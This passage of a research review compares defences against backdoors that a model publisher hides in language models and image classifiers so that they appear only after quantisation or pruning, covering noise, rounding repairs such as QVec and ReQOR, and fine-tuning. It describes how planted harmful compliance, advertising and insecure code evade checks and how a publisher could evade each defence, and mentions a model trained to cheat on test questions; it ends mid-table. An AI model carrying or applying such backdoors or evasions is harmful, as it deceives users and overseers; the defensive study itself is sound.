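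The tests covered three pruning methods available to users of vLLM, a popular program for running language models. Magnitude pruning scores a weight by its size alone. Wanda multiplies the size by the strength of the inputs that reach the weight, which it measures on sample text. SparseGPT uses a related score and then adjusts the surviving weights to make up for the lost ones. A publisher doesn't need to know which method the user will choose, because all three rank the weights similarly. In most cases, pruning removed more than 99% of the weights that hid the behaviour.

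Before pruning, a manipulated Qwen2.5-7B complied with 9.3% of harmful requests, against 7.7% for the original. After pruning with Wanda removed half its weights, it complied with 93.0%, against 22.0% for the original pruned in the same way. Planted advertising in the same model rose from 0.1% of answers to 99.5%. The attack was weaker in some settings. For example, with light SparseGPT pruning, the advertisement appeared in only 9.1% of Llama 3.1-8B's answers.

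Pruning sets a low-ranked weight to zero unless the noise moves it out of the pruned group. The weight has no nearby rounding boundary that weak noise could push it across.

If the weights in a layer follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.02, magnitude pruning at 50% removes every weight smaller than about 0.0135. The smallest 5% of weights are all below 0.00125, so the noise would have to change one of them by at least 0.012 for it to survive. That is 12 standard deviations of the noise at σ = 0.001. Pruning only 20% of the weights lowers the threshold to about 0.005, but even then fewer than one in a thousand of the smallest weights would survive. Noise with σ = 0.01 would let many more survive, but that level ruins language models.

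Noise strong enough to have an effect might even make the unpruned model misbehave. Egashira and colleagues designed the adjustments that hide the behaviour to be more fragile than the behaviour itself. Noise could therefore break the adjustments before it disrupts the behaviour, much as moderate noise made the trigger work again in Ma and colleagues' image classifiers.

Quantising a model after pruning gives indirect evidence about adding noise at that stage. Egashira and colleagues quantised pruned copies of the manipulated Qwen2.5-7B to 8 or 4 bits, and the planted behaviours kept between 85% and 128% of their earlier success rates. Rounding to 4 bits usually changes weights by more than noise of 0.001 does, so the behaviours would probably survive that noise too. However, rounding errors are not Gaussian, and the test covered one model.

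Egashira and colleagues also tested a defence that changes the sample text Wanda and SparseGPT use to choose which weights to remove. They replaced the usual general text with harmful requests paired with refusals. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each model complied with after pruning removed half its weights.

| Model | Method | General text | Safety text | Hiding weights restored | Lowest-ranked weights restored |
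|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | SparseGPT | 36.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 3.3 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | Wanda | 92.3 | 93.3 | 1.3 | 35.7 |
| OLMo-2-7B | SparseGPT | 89.3 | 1.0 | 2.7 | 54.7 |
| OLMo-2-7B | Wanda | 80.7 | 86.7 | 5.0 | 71.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | SparseGPT | 86.7 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 34.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Wanda | 93.0 | 90.3 | 14.0 | 75.3 |

Safety text nearly removed the behaviour under SparseGPT, probably because that method adjusts the surviving weights to fit the sample text. It lowered scores on ability benchmarks by an average of 3.6 points and had almost no effect under Wanda. The user also has to know that the hidden behaviour is compliance with harmful requests, since someone trying to prevent hidden advertising would have little reason to choose safety text.

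The last two columns show compliance after the team restored 5% of the weights. When they restored the weights that hid the behaviour, compliance fell to between 0% and 14%. A user can't do this, because identifying those weights requires the scores from before the manipulation. A user can instead restore the 5% that rank lowest in the released model, but this left compliance as high as 75.3%. The adjustments that hid the behaviour had moved some of the adjusted weights up the ranking, so they were no longer all in the lowest 5%.

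### A trusted model with a manipulated adapter

Many users customise a language model with an adapter, a small set of extra weights whose output the software adds to that of the original, or base, model. They often compress the base and leave the adapter at full precision. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments*, showed that the adapter alone can carry a behaviour that appears after compression. The adapter responds to the ordinary rounding error that compression creates in an untampered base.

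One of their manipulated adapters was for content moderation. With the full-precision base, it and the harmless adapter they built it from each labelled 7.33% of the targeted unsafe requests as safe. After they compressed the base with NF4, the manipulated adapter labelled 70.67% of these requests as safe and the harmless one 7.67%. They also made an adapter that labels negative financial news as neutral and one that calls the wrong software function. Across five 4-bit compression methods, the three adapters produced the attacker's answer on 47.67% to 100% of targeted inputs.

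A user could add noise to the base before compressing it, which would change the rounding error that the adapter responds to. The size of the change should follow the simple theory of noise and rounding more closely than in a manipulated model, because no cleaning has pushed the base's weights against the edges of their intervals. With the NF4 interval widths of Qwen2.5-3B, noise of σ = 0.001 leaves about two-thirds of the main component of the error. That may be too small a change to stop the attack, particularly since Li and colleagues trained their adapters to tolerate variations in the error so that they would work with settings the publisher hadn't seen.

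Noise of about 0.003 would remove nearly all of that component and might stop the attack, but it would probably do much more damage to the base. The adapter is not rounded in this arrangement, so adding noise to it could only damage its weights directly, along with its useful function.

Li and colleagues instead propose running the same labelled inputs through the adapter twice, once with the full-precision base and once with the compressed one. The user groups the inputs and counts how many answers in each group were right before compression but wrong after it. The groups are needed because an overall score can hide the attack. On inputs outside the targeted class, the manipulated moderation adapter scored at least 94.07% on F1, a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms, under every compression method. The harmless adapter scored between 90.23% and 92.24%.

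If an adapter fails the check, the user can shrink all its weights, set the smallest ones to zero, or train it further on the compressed base with trusted labels. Li and colleagues report that zeroing small weights leaves most of the attack intact.

### A publisher who expects noise

Most of the defence's measured successes are against attacks designed without noise in mind. A publisher who expects noise can switch to a manipulation that already survives it, and using very large weights is an obvious candidate.

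The randomness of the noise gives the user little protection against such a publisher, since different draws should give similar models. If users all copy σ = 0.001 from published experiments, the publisher can also easily guess the noise level.

Yang and colleagues tested a publisher who knows the defence in advance, but the defence was QVec, their own weight correction, rather than noise. This publisher planted very large weights throughout the network. The tactic badly damaged the image classifiers. ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8 bits fell from 90.23% under the original attack to 61.23%, which any user would notice. Gemma-2B was damaged less. Its compressed version still inserted the advertisement in 89.7% of answers, and its MMLU score was 36.7%, compared with 39.3% under the original attack.

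QVec still cut the advertising to 0.33%, so planting large weights does not automatically defeat every correction. This is little evidence of how well noise would have worked, because QVec makes a directed change to the weights and noise makes a random one. Noise did fail to stop the more selective attack of Zhan and colleagues. That attack also lowered the model's MMLU score only slightly before compression, from 62.30% for the clean Llama-3.2-3B to 59.92% for the manipulated one.

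## How does noise compare with repairing the rounding step?

Adding noise requires no information about what rounding did to a model. A user who has the full-precision weights can compute each weight's rounding error, and researchers have used this information to develop several repairs since 2024. On language models, noise with σ = 0.001 suppresses most of the attacks tested so far about as well as the best of these repairs. But the repairs do much better on 4-bit image classifiers, and some preserve more of the model's ability. One of them, ReQOR, also stops the attack with very large weights, which noise can't stop.

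### Rounding some weights the other way

Li, Cai and colleagues (2024) studied image classifiers in *Nearest is Not Dearest* and traced these backdoors mainly to rounding each weight to the nearest allowed value. They also found that the backdoor's activation was closely related to the size of the rounding errors in each neuron. Their defence, EFRAP, chooses whether to round each weight up or down. It favours rounding away from the nearest value where errors are large, while keeping each layer's activations close to their original values.

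Reversing the direction in which a weight is rounded adds the least error when its rounding error is already large. If the allowed values are 0.010 apart, a weight of 0.0148 normally rounds down to 0.010, an error of −0.0048. Rounding it up to 0.020 gives an error of +0.0052, which is only slightly larger but in the opposite direction. Reversing the rounding of a weight of 0.0105 would increase the size of its error from 0.0005 to 0.0095. Large errors also occur at the edges of the rounding intervals, where the publisher's cleaning leaves many weights.

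Seo and colleagues describe FlipGuard, one of two defences from 2026 that apply similar ideas to language models, as modifying the weights with high rounding error. The user must choose the share k of weights to change. They used 15%, one of the settings from the original study.

*Breaking the Rounding Trap* (Zheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) presented QuantGuard, which learns rounding decisions by gradient descent. Ordinary rounding jumps between values and so provides no useful gradient, so QuantGuard replaces each decision with a variable that changes smoothly. It balances three aims: reversing the rounding where errors are large, preserving the model's output probabilities, and keeping the weights close to their original values. The user then quantises the adjusted weights with the usual software. Zheng and colleagues say the method needs little computation, but it still requires optimisation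 and some harmless text. Seo and colleagues gave it 1,000 examples, as in the original study.

### Pushing weights away from their rounded values

QVec, the correction Yang and colleagues proposed, needs no gradients. It first quantises the model and computes each weight's rounding error, δ = Q(W) − W, where W is the original weights and Q(W) is the rounded ones. It then moves each weight slightly in the opposite direction, to W − αδ, and quantises the result.

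The table shows this applied with α = 0.3 to the four weights from the earlier explanation of noise. Without a defence, all four round to 0.010.

| Original weight | δ | Weight after correction | QVec rounds it to | Chance that noise of σ = 0.001 rounds it to 0.020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0105 | −0.0005 | 0.01065 | 0.010 | about 3 in a million |
| 0.0130 | −0.0030 | 0.0139 | 0.010 | 2.3% |
| 0.0140 | −0.0040 | 0.0152 | 0.020 | 16% |
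| 0.0148 | −0.0048 | 0.0162 | 0.020 | 42% |

On an even grid, QVec reverses the rounding direction of the weights with the largest errors. A weight's rounded value changes if its error exceeds 1/(1 + α) of the largest possible error. If weights are spread evenly across their intervals, the share that changes is α/(1 + α), or 23% for α = 0.3. This share doesn't depend on the width of the intervals, so the user doesn't have to match σ to each format.

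The user still has to choose α. Yang and colleagues try several values and keep those that preserve enough accuracy, typically 95% or 98% of the original score, both before and after quantisation. For language models, they measure accuracy with MMLU. If no value passes, they set α to zero and leave the model unprotected, which happened with one 4-bit classifier at the 98% threshold. Each value requires another round of quantisation and testing, but no training.

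Among the values of α that pass the accuracy test, QVec's algorithm selects the one with the lowest attack success rate. A user can't measure that rate without examples of the attack, although Yang and colleagues say that QVec needs none. A user could instead copy a published value of α, just as they could copy a published noise level. In the Gemma-2B experiment where Yang and colleagues varied α, values between 0.2 and 0.4 worked best.

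QVec can also overcorrect. In the earlier NF4 example, cleaning would have raised every weight by 0.0005 without the intervals. Noise of 0.001 produces about 90% of that rise by pushing half of the weights stuck at the upper edge into the next interval. QVec pushes all of them across, along with others just below the edge. It moves about 18.7% of the weights up a step and 4.4% down, for an average rise of 0.0010, twice the 0.0005 that cleaning alone would have produced without the intervals.

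In the code-security tests, QVec did more than undo the rounding. StarCoder-1B wrote secure code 49% of the time at full precision, but 77% of the time after QVec and compression to 8 bits. Under FP4 the rate rose from 76.8% to 90.0%, and under NF4 from 79.7% to 88.8%. A method that only undid the rounding would have returned the compressed model to its full-precision rate, as noise did at 8 bits (48.4%). Yang and colleagues present the higher rates as a success, which they are for security.

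### Correcting the outputs of each layer

A second line of work corrects the activations and leaves the rounded weights unchanged. In *Purifying Quantization-conditioned Backdoors via Layer-wise Activation Correction with Distribution Approximation*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2024) found that quantisation shifts the activations of backdoor-related neurons even on harmless images, though the shift is larger on images with the trigger. Their method moves each layer's activations in the quantised classifier back towards those of the full-precision one. Since the user has no triggered images, the method estimates those images' activations from the averages and spreads stored in the classifier's batch-normalisation layers.

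Language models generally lack those layers. They also generate one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and take each one back in as input, so small errors can accumulate over an answer. Seo and colleagues designed ReQOR for language models.

ReQOR compares the original and rounded versions of each weight matrix on identical inputs, so the differences at a late layer don't include errors carried over from earlier layers, as they would if the two whole models were run side by side. The inputs come from the compressed model as it answers 50 harmless prompts, with up to 16 tokens per answer.

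1. For each input, subtract the output of the rounded matrix from that of the original matrix.
2. Stack these differences in a table and use singular value decomposition, a standard method of linear algebra, to find the directions in which they are largest.
3. Keep the r largest directions as the columns of a matrix B.
4. When the compressed model runs, restore the original output along those directions and leave the rest as it is.

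In symbols, if a matrix gives the output y_F before rounding and y_Q after it, the repaired output is

y_Q + (y_F − y_Q)BBᵀ.

Suppose a matrix has two outputs, and the differences on three inputs are (0.6, 0.1), (−0.4, 0.05) and (0.5, −0.1). The main direction is almost exactly (1, 0), because nearly all the error is in the first output. If the original matrix gives (3.0, 1.0) and the rounded one gives (2.4, 0.9), repairing only that direction gives about (3.0, 0.9).

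The user doesn't have to keep the original weights to do this. Apart from any constant term, y_F − y_Q is the input z multiplied by the rounding error in the matrix. ReQOR therefore multiplies that error by B once in advance and stores the result as a small adapter, without any training. However, the adapter has to run alongside the compressed model, whereas noise, QVec and QuantGuard all produce an ordinary quantised model.

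The extra memory depends on r. Averaged over four models and three formats, the quantised models occupied 2.81 gibibytes. This rose to 2.90 with 32 directions per matrix and to 4.90 with every direction that appeared in the 50 answers.

The larger figure is hard to justify. The same models take 9.74 gibibytes at 32 bits, so they would need about 4.87 at 16 bits. A user with enough memory for the full version of ReQOR could usually run the model without quantising it. Using less text makes the full repair smaller. For Qwen2.5-3B, using ten prompts instead of 50 cut the average adapter from 2,653 to 570 mebibytes, and the planted behaviours still appeared in only 0.81% of outputs.

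### Is the rounding error structured?

All these repairs assume that some parts of the rounding error matter more than others. As evidence, Yang and colleagues report that moving gradually from the original weights to the rounded ones, along W + αδ, changes the behaviour gradually from good to bad, though they give no rates for the points in between. In manipulated models, quantisation also made the attacker's preferred answers more likely consistently across prompts, while in clean models its effects were small and had no consistent direction. This second result is weaker evidence than it looks, because any successful attack must make those answers more likely.

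Their shuffling experiment is a better test. They randomly rearranged the values of δ within each layer, which keeps the size of the correction but destroys its direction. The shuffled correction worked best at α ≈ 0.8, compared with 0.2 to 0.4 for the real one, and was less effective even then. Direction therefore matters, but a random change two to four times as large still had some effect. On an even grid, a shuffled δ scaled by 0.8 is about as large as Gaussian noise with σ = 0.23Δ, which in the simple theory removes about two-thirds of the main component of the rounding error.

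The structure extends through the whole network. When Yang and colleagues corrected only the first six of Gemma-2B's 18 blocks of layers, or only the middle six, the planted behaviour dropped sharply at around α = 0.4. Correcting only the last six reduced it more gradually. Repairing a third of the network can therefore be enough, which may be one reason noise works even when it removes only part of the error.

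Seo and colleagues compared repairs along different sets of 32 directions. The table gives the percentage of outputs with the planted behaviour, averaged over three formats.

| Model and behaviour | No repair | 32 largest | 32 random | 32 smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, advertisement | 76.44 | 0.00 | 64.31 | 75.11 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, refusal | 17.78 | 0.00 | 12.36 | 15.78 |
| Gemma-2-2B, harmful compliance | 88.89 | 0.00 | 85.42 | 86.22 |

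Repairing even the single largest direction in each matrix brought all three behaviours to zero in every format. But the comparison with random directions doesn't hold the size of the repair constant. In these models the largest direction alone contains about a third or more of the total squared error, while 32 random directions, out of 675 to 850, contain only about 4% or 5% on average. The random repair may have failed only because it corrected so little of the error.

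In another test, Seo and colleagues gave each method the same number of directions but took them from the rounding error in the weights, without looking at any inputs. The behaviours still appeared in 30.0% of outputs on average with one direction per matrix, but in 0.74% with 32. So the inputs help to find a repair that needs few directions, but a large enough repair also works without them. Seo and colleagues say their results don't establish a separate "malicious" set of directions.

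### Image classifiers

Yang and colleagues tested noise, EFRAP, activation correction and QVec on the same manipulated classifiers. The next table averages the results over the five combinations of classifier and image collection introduced earlier. The first figure is the percentage of triggered images on which the backdoor worked, and the figure in brackets is accuracy on ordinary images. QVec had to keep 95% of the original accuracy.

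| Attack and bits | Noise, σ = 0.001 | Activation correction | QVec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-stage, 8-bit | 11.1 (77.8) | 1.1 (76.9) | 0.3 (75.7) |
| Three-stage, 4-bit | 46.9 (72.4) | 9.0 (70.4) | 6.9 (71.0) |
| Hong and colleagues, 8-bit | 54.0 (75.3) | 5.8 (76.7) | 1.5 (74.0) |
| Hong and colleagues, 4-bit | 92.7 (64.6) | 1.8 (71.8) | 4.8 (68.8) |

Both repairs are far more effective than noise here. The difference is clearest against the attack of Hong and colleagues, which has no cleaning stage to leave weights at the edges of their intervals. A repair that uses the actual rounding error doesn't depend on weights being at the edges.

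EFRAP was also effective in most cases, with two clear exceptions. The trigger still worked on 47.5% of images in the 8-bit VGG13 under the attack of Hong and colleagues, and on 38.6% in the 4-bit MobileNetV2 on Tiny-ImageNet under the three-stage attack. With activation correction, the trigger worked on a similar share of images in that MobileNetV2 (36.7%), and both methods cut the model's accuracy from about 33% to 20%. With QVec, the trigger worked on 12.9% of images and accuracy was 31.0%. However, QVec may have had an advantage throughout the comparison if Yang and colleagues used attack success to choose α, as their algorithm specifies.

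### Language models

The gap largely disappears on language models. Seo and colleagues tested four models, each with nine average rates of planted behaviour, one for each pairing of attack and behaviour. The table gives the mean and the highest of these 36 rates for each defence, and the average change in MMLU on manipulated and clean models. The last column covers the attack with very large weights. The team adapted L²QER, a method for reducing ordinary rounding error, for comparison.

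| Defence | Mean rate | Highest rate | MMLU change, manipulated | MMLU change, clean | Mean rate, very large weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.4 | 100.0 | – | – | 68.17 |
| Noise, σ = 0.001 | 1.0 | 10.9 | −0.7 | −0.8 | 58.67 |
| QVec, α = 0.3 | 0.9 | 6.2 | −6.9 | −0.5 | 65.58 |
| QuantGuard | 2.3 | 63.0 | +0.3 | −0.1 | 69.42 |
| FlipGuard, k = 15% | 6.7 | 33.1 | −1.9 | −1.6 | not tested |
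| L²QER, 32 directions | 19.7 | 60.9 | +2.2 | not tested | not tested |
| ReQOR, 32 directions | 1.7 | 11.8 | +1.3 | not tested | 6.92 |
| ReQOR, all directions | 0.9 | 11.3 | +2.2 | +1.5 | 0.33 |

Leaving aside the last column, noise suppresses the planted behaviours as well as the full version of ReQOR, and slightly better than the compact version. The full-precision models themselves averaged 1.4%, so there was little left for any defence to remove. (The clean-model noise level is not stated.)

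Noise leaves models less capable than repairing the rounding step does. Manipulated models repaired with the compact version of ReQOR scored about two points higher on MMLU than those treated with noise. This is because ReQOR stores extra numbers that also correct ordinary rounding errors, improving even clean models, whereas noise can only add to those errors. Correcting errors in general isn't enough to remove the planted behaviours, though. L²QER raised MMLU as much as the full version of ReQOR but left the behaviours in a fifth of outputs.

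A single large failure raises QuantGuard's average. It left one Gemma-2-2B release complying with 63% of harmful requests, while its other 35 rates averaged 0.6%, the lowest of any method. That release was barely functional, scoring about 25% on MMLU at full precision, so the failure may be weak evidence about usable models. QuantGuard also preserved MMLU better than noise on all four models.

After contrastive training, noise left the 8-bit Qwen2.5-1.5B refusing 29.33% of harmless requests, while QuantGuard reduced the rate to 1.33% and QVec to 3.33%. The failure of noise was probably not due to an unlucky draw, because the full version of ReQOR, which adds no random noise, left a similar rate of 30.67%. The full-precision model refused none of the requests, so it seems that even a fairly close approximation of that model can refuse too often.

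### Why QVec's results differ between papers

QVec lowered MMLU scores by between 4.87 and 11.44 points on the four manipulated models, much more than any other defence. In the tests by Yang and colleagues on Gemma-2B, it lowered scores by an average of 2.4 points, compared with 2.7 for noise. They also found QVec clearly better than noise at restoring code security and better at removing advertisements at 8 bits (0.07% remained with QVec and 2.73% with noise). Results on refusals were mixed, and under FP4 QVec left 10.3% compared with 3.73% for noise.

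Much of the difference probably comes from how the two teams chose α. Seo and colleagues fixed it at 0.3 because their defender can't measure attack success. This lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's MMLU score by an average of 1.1 points at 8 bits, 7.3 under NF4 and 9.4 under FP4. In two of the 4-bit cases with contrastive training, the score fell from above 55% to below 29%, which is close to chance.

A user could have noticed this without knowing about the attack. In 12 of the 27 Qwen2.5-1.5B cases, the compressed model kept less than 95% of its MMLU score, so it would have failed the strict version of the accuracy test. A user who applied that test would have chosen a smaller α, which would have done less damage but perhaps given weaker protection. Yang and colleagues must have used a looser limit for language models, since their NF4 copy of Gemma-2B with planted advertising kept only 82% of its score.

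Overcorrection seems to have caused much of the damage. QVec lowered the clean models' scores by only half a point on average, against 6.9 points for the manipulated models. If larger rounding errors were the only cause, the two drops should be similar. On an even grid, α = 0.3 raises the typical rounding error by about 15%, only slightly more than noise of 0.001 does under NF4. But in a manipulated model, QVec moves many weights together in the direction of the cleaning, and these coordinated changes add up when they go too far.

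### Very large weights

Repairs that work by changing the rounding are no better than noise against the attack with very large weights. In the earlier example, a planted weight widened the intervals in its block so much that every weight smaller than 0.034 rounded to zero. A weight of 0.02 then has δ = −0.02, and QVec with α = 0.3 moves it to 0.026, which still rounds to zero. Rounding the weight up wouldn't help either, because the next allowed value is 0.068, more than three times the original weight.

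This result also limits what we can conclude from the QVec team's own test. QVec withstood the very large weights that Yang and colleagues planted to make an existing kind of backdoor harder to correct. The attack by Zhan and colleagues instead uses very large weights to switch off part of the network.

ReQOR can restore that part because its adapter doesn't have to use the allowed values. Repairing all the directions left the planted behaviour in at most 1.33% of outputs in each of the eight cases. The compact version was less reliable on the largest model, Qwen2.5-7B, which still complied with 22.00% of harmful requests under NF4 and 28.67% under FP4. The version that fully stops the attack therefore uses about as much memory as not quantising, at least with 50 prompts. Seo and colleagues don't report whether a full repair from fewer prompts would also stop it.

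### Attacks aimed at the repair

Seo and colleagues ran every defence in the language-model comparison, and their own method, ReQOR, came out best overall, just as QVec did in the paper by Yang and colleagues. Neither result is surprising, since each team knows its own method best and chose the test conditions. ReQOR has also been tested against a narrower range of attackers than QVec, because Seo and colleagues did not include a publisher who knows about ReQOR and tries to evade it.

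The most obvious way to evade ReQOR is to exploit the 50 harmless prompts it uses to find the main directions of error. A publisher could try to arrange the weights so that the harmful error is small on such prompts and large on others. A backdoor that also needs a rare phrase in the input might do this, since the prompts wouldn't contain the phrase. Noise and QVec change the weights without using any text, so this trick wouldn't affect them.

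Some evidence suggests that ReQOR can handle unfamiliar inputs. It suppressed compliance with harmful requests even though its prompts contained none. Seo and colleagues also replaced the general prompts with everyday conversations, mathematics problems or programming tasks. In three of the five cases, the planted behaviour stayed at zero whichever prompts they used. In one of the harder cases, a Gemma-2-2B model that complied with harmful requests, the compact version of ReQOR left the behaviour at between 4.67% and 10.89%, depending on the prompts, while the full version left it at 1.70% or less. But none of these models had been built to hide its error from the prompts, as a publisher who had read about ReQOR would try to do.

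## How does noise compare with robust training?

Noise and the rounding repairs change a released model without training it. Training is in principle stronger, because it can move weights further and towards a chosen goal. When Hong and colleagues tried both noise and fine-tuning on the same compromised image classifier, fine-tuning removed a backdoor that random noise left almost intact. In separate experiments on language models, noise did better, and it also needs no data and far less memory than training.

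A developer can train a model for robustness before releasing it, or a user can retrain it after downloading it. Only the user's retraining can protect against a dishonest publisher.

### What a developer's training can protect

An honest developer can train a model so that ordinary rounding does little harm, but rounding may do little harm to safety behaviour even without this training. Dong, Li and Guo (2025) found in *Durable Quantization Conditioned Misalignment Attack on Large Language Models* that three safety-trained chat models complied with 7%, 5% and 0% of harmful requests, both before and after 8-bit rounding.

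A malicious publisher can leave out robust training or undo it. The publisher need not be the original developer. In Dong and colleagues' scenario, an attacker downloads a well-trained public model, manipulates it and uploads the result. Training on 100 harmful examples raised Llama-2-7b-chat's compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 97%. After the cleaning stage, the model complied with 1% of them at full precision and 95% at 8 bits.

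The theorem of Bakman and colleagues implies that users can't check a claim of robust training by querying the model. They also prove that the amount of misbehaviour that can stay hidden in a model until an update has no upper limit and can grow in proportion to the number of surplus weights.

Even an honest developer may lose control of the training. Hong and colleagues simulated federated learning, in which many participants train one model together and a server combines their updates. Five of the 100 participants were malicious. They behaved normally for about 2,000 rounds, then raised the success rate of a backdoor in the compressed model from 20% to 81% over the next 350.

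### Fine-tuning a language model before compression

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new examples. If a user does this at full precision, some weights move out of the rounding interval the publisher chose. Ma and colleagues expected retraining to remove their backdoor but didn't recommend it, because people who download a ready-made model often lack the computing power and expertise to do it.

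A rough calculation shows that ordinary fine-tuning can move weights far enough to cross into another quantization interval. Alpaca, a popular collection of instructions and answers, has 52,000 examples, so one pass in batches of 32 takes about 1,600 steps. At a learning rate of 0.00001, a weight that moved the same way at every step would travel about 0.016, more than twice the average NF4 interval in Qwen2.5-3B. Real weights change direction and travel much less, but a tiny change is enough for those that the publisher's cleaning left at the edge of an interval.

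Dong and colleagues tested this on two small chat models, InternLM2-Chat-1.8b and Gemma-1.1-2b-it. They planted compliance with harmful requests using either the three-stage attack of Egashira and colleagues or one they designed themselves to survive fine-tuning. They then fine-tuned the models on Alpaca or Dolly, a collection of 15,000 instructions. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests each model complied with.

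| Model and fine-tuning data | Three-stage attack, full precision | Three-stage attack, 8-bit | Durable attack, full precision | Durable attack, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2, none | 3 | 94 | 3 | 92 |
| InternLM2, Alpaca | 3 | 29 | 10 | 65 |
| InternLM2, Dolly | 6 | 16 | 11 | 41 |
| Gemma, none | 6 | 95 | 9 | 94 |
| Gemma, Alpaca | 12 | 13 | 17 | 53 |
| Gemma, Dolly | 12 | 15 | 16 | 56 |

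Fine-tuning greatly weakened the three-stage attack, even though neither dataset was chosen with the attack in mind. In Gemma, it removed nearly all the effect of compression, since the 8-bit model complied only one to three percentage points more often than the full-precision model. Most of the remaining compliance came from the fine-tuning itself, which raised the full-precision model's compliance rate from 6% to 12%. Noise had no comparable side effect in most tests, although it may have slightly weakened the safety training of one Gemma-2-2B model.

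The durable attack survived much better. Dong and colleagues built it by finding weights that change a lot when a model learns harmful behaviour but little when it learns ordinary tasks, and changing only those. A user's later fine-tuning then mostly changes other weights.

This protection wears off with longer training. The next table shows the percentage of harmful requests that the 8-bit InternLM2 complied with after up to five passes through Alpaca.

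| Passes through Alpaca | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-stage attack | 94 | 44 | 14 | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| Durable attack | 92 | 78 | 24 | 23 | 17 | 11 |

The untouched InternLM2 complied with 7%, so three passes were enough to remove the three-stage attack, and five passes left only a little of the durable one. The 29% and 65% in the first table lie between the results for one and two passes, which suggests those runs were fairly short. A user who fine-tunes briefly for another purpose therefore can't count on removing a hidden behaviour.

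Noise did better than robust training against the same kinds of attack. With σ = 0.001, Seo and colleagues reduced harmful compliance under Dong and colleagues' attack from 78–85% to 1.3–5.6%, averaged over three formats. Under the three-stage attack, harmful compliance fell to zero in all four models. The comparison is indirect because the two teams used different models, but the result makes sense because the durable attack avoids the weights that fine-tuning moves most, whereas noise moves every weight.

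Changing the prompt takes less effort than either method, but it didn't work when Dong and colleagues tried it. They gave their compressed models a safety prompt with three worked examples, and the models still complied with 95% to 97% of harmful requests.

### A direct comparison on an image classifier

In 2021, Hong and colleagues compared fine-tuning against adding noise on the two ResNet18 classifiers from their CIFAR-10 experiments. One classifier had a backdoor, and the other had been sabotaged to lose accuracy after compression. They either fine-tuned the whole classifier on a small part of the training data or added random noise to its weights, about as large as the changes rounding makes. They averaged the results over ten runs.

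| Treatment | Backdoor works, 8-bit | Backdoor works, 4-bit | Accuracy of sabotaged classifier, 8-bit | Accuracy of sabotaged classifier, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.2% | 100% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Noise | about 99% | about 99% | 92.0% | 13.1% |
| Fine-tuning | 11.0% | 10.3% | 93.4% | 85.7% |

Fine-tuning removed the backdoor completely. Even a classifier without a backdoor would assign about 10% of the test images to the attacker's class, because about that share belongs to it. Fine-tuning also restored the sabotaged classifier to the accuracy of a clean one (93.6% at 8 bits and 84.7% at 4 bits). Noise repaired the sabotage at 8 bits but not at 4, and did not affect the backdoor.

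Noise in the weights may fail here because this attack also rounds activations, which the noise can't prevent. The noise should counter much of the weight rounding, since on an even grid, noise with the same typical size as the rounding error has σ = 0.29Δ and should leave only about 19% of the main component of that error. Another result from the same paper suggests that the activations matter a great deal. A compression method called OMSE cut the backdoor's success to 25% when it clipped extreme activations, but only to 88% with the clipping switched off.

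The comparison therefore shows that fine-tuning can remove a backdoor that noise can't. It is weaker evidence about the three-stage attacks on language models, which round only the weights and leave many of them at the edges of their intervals. Nobody seems to have compared noise and fine-tuning on the same manipulated language model. Seo and colleagues' comparison of defences, for example, includes no method that retrains the model.

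Retraining only part of a model is much less effective. Hong and colleagues took classifiers compromised on Tiny-ImageNet and retrained only the last layer to recognise CIFAR-10 images, a common way to reuse a model. The sabotaged version scored about 74% at full precision but only 20% to 24% after compression, whereas a clean version still scored 71% at 4 bits. In the backdoored version, the backdoor survived with a different target. The trigger made the model label 70% of images as birds, which was not the class the attacker had chosen.

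### Why fine-tuning sometimes changes too little

Li and colleagues are less optimistic about fine-tuning classifiers. In *Purifying Quantization-conditioned Backdoors* (2024), they argue that a manipulated model already fits ordinary examples well, so training on more of them produces only small corrections and barely changes the weights involved in the backdoor. In their work on EFRAP, they likewise concluded that existing backdoor defences had only minor effects on these attacks or were not feasible.

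This differs from Hong and colleagues' result, but both could be right. The outcome should depend on the attack, the learning rate, the length of training and how unfamiliar the new data are. The chat models presumably had more to learn from Alpaca than a CIFAR-10 classifier has to learn from more CIFAR-10 images. Hong and colleagues also suspect that their attack leaves a classifier in an unstable state that fine-tuning easily undoes. The three-stage attack may not have this weakness.

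*Logit Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* (2026) describes a more forceful kind of retraining for classifiers. The user first trains the model to separate the attacker's class clearly from the others, then deletes whichever groups of weights linked to that class changed most. The deletion makes later fine-tuning less likely to revive the backdoor. The tests included two quantisation-conditioned backdoors and one that appears after pruning. However, the method relies on the attack having a target class, and an attack that makes a language model write insecure code has none.

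### Data, memory and skill

Fine-tuning a small model doesn't take long. Egashira and colleagues removed the planted behaviour from StarCoder-1b in 66 minutes by retraining it without the rounding constraints. But they had planted the vulnerabilities themselves and had examples of secure code that matched them.

Memory is a bigger obstacle. The AdamW optimiser normally stores four numbers for each weight: the weight, its gradient and two running averages. For Llama-2-7b at 32 bits, this comes to about 104 gigabytes, compared with 3.3 gigabytes for the 4-bit model that the user wants to run. Adding noise requires only the full-precision weights, which the software can process one layer at a time.

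Many users save memory by compressing a model first and then training a small adapter on top. This is the wrong order for the defence, because the planted behaviour is already active when training begins. The adapter might learn to suppress it, but the compressed weights stay the same.

Hong and colleagues add that a user with enough data and computing power to retrain a large model could train a small one from scratch instead. That seems too strong today, since fine-tuning a language model takes far less data than building one. Dong and colleagues assume that users often fine-tune models for their own purposes anyway. Fine-tuning gives those users some protection without extra work, and they can still add noise before compressing.

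Skill matters too, even when the trainer knows exactly which behaviour to remove. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following a planted hint to a wrong answer, then tried to remove the habit with 1,000 examples. "Cheating" below is the share of questions that the model answered correctly without the hint but changed to the planted wrong answer with it.

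| Training method | Cheating | Accuracy without hints |
|---|---|---|
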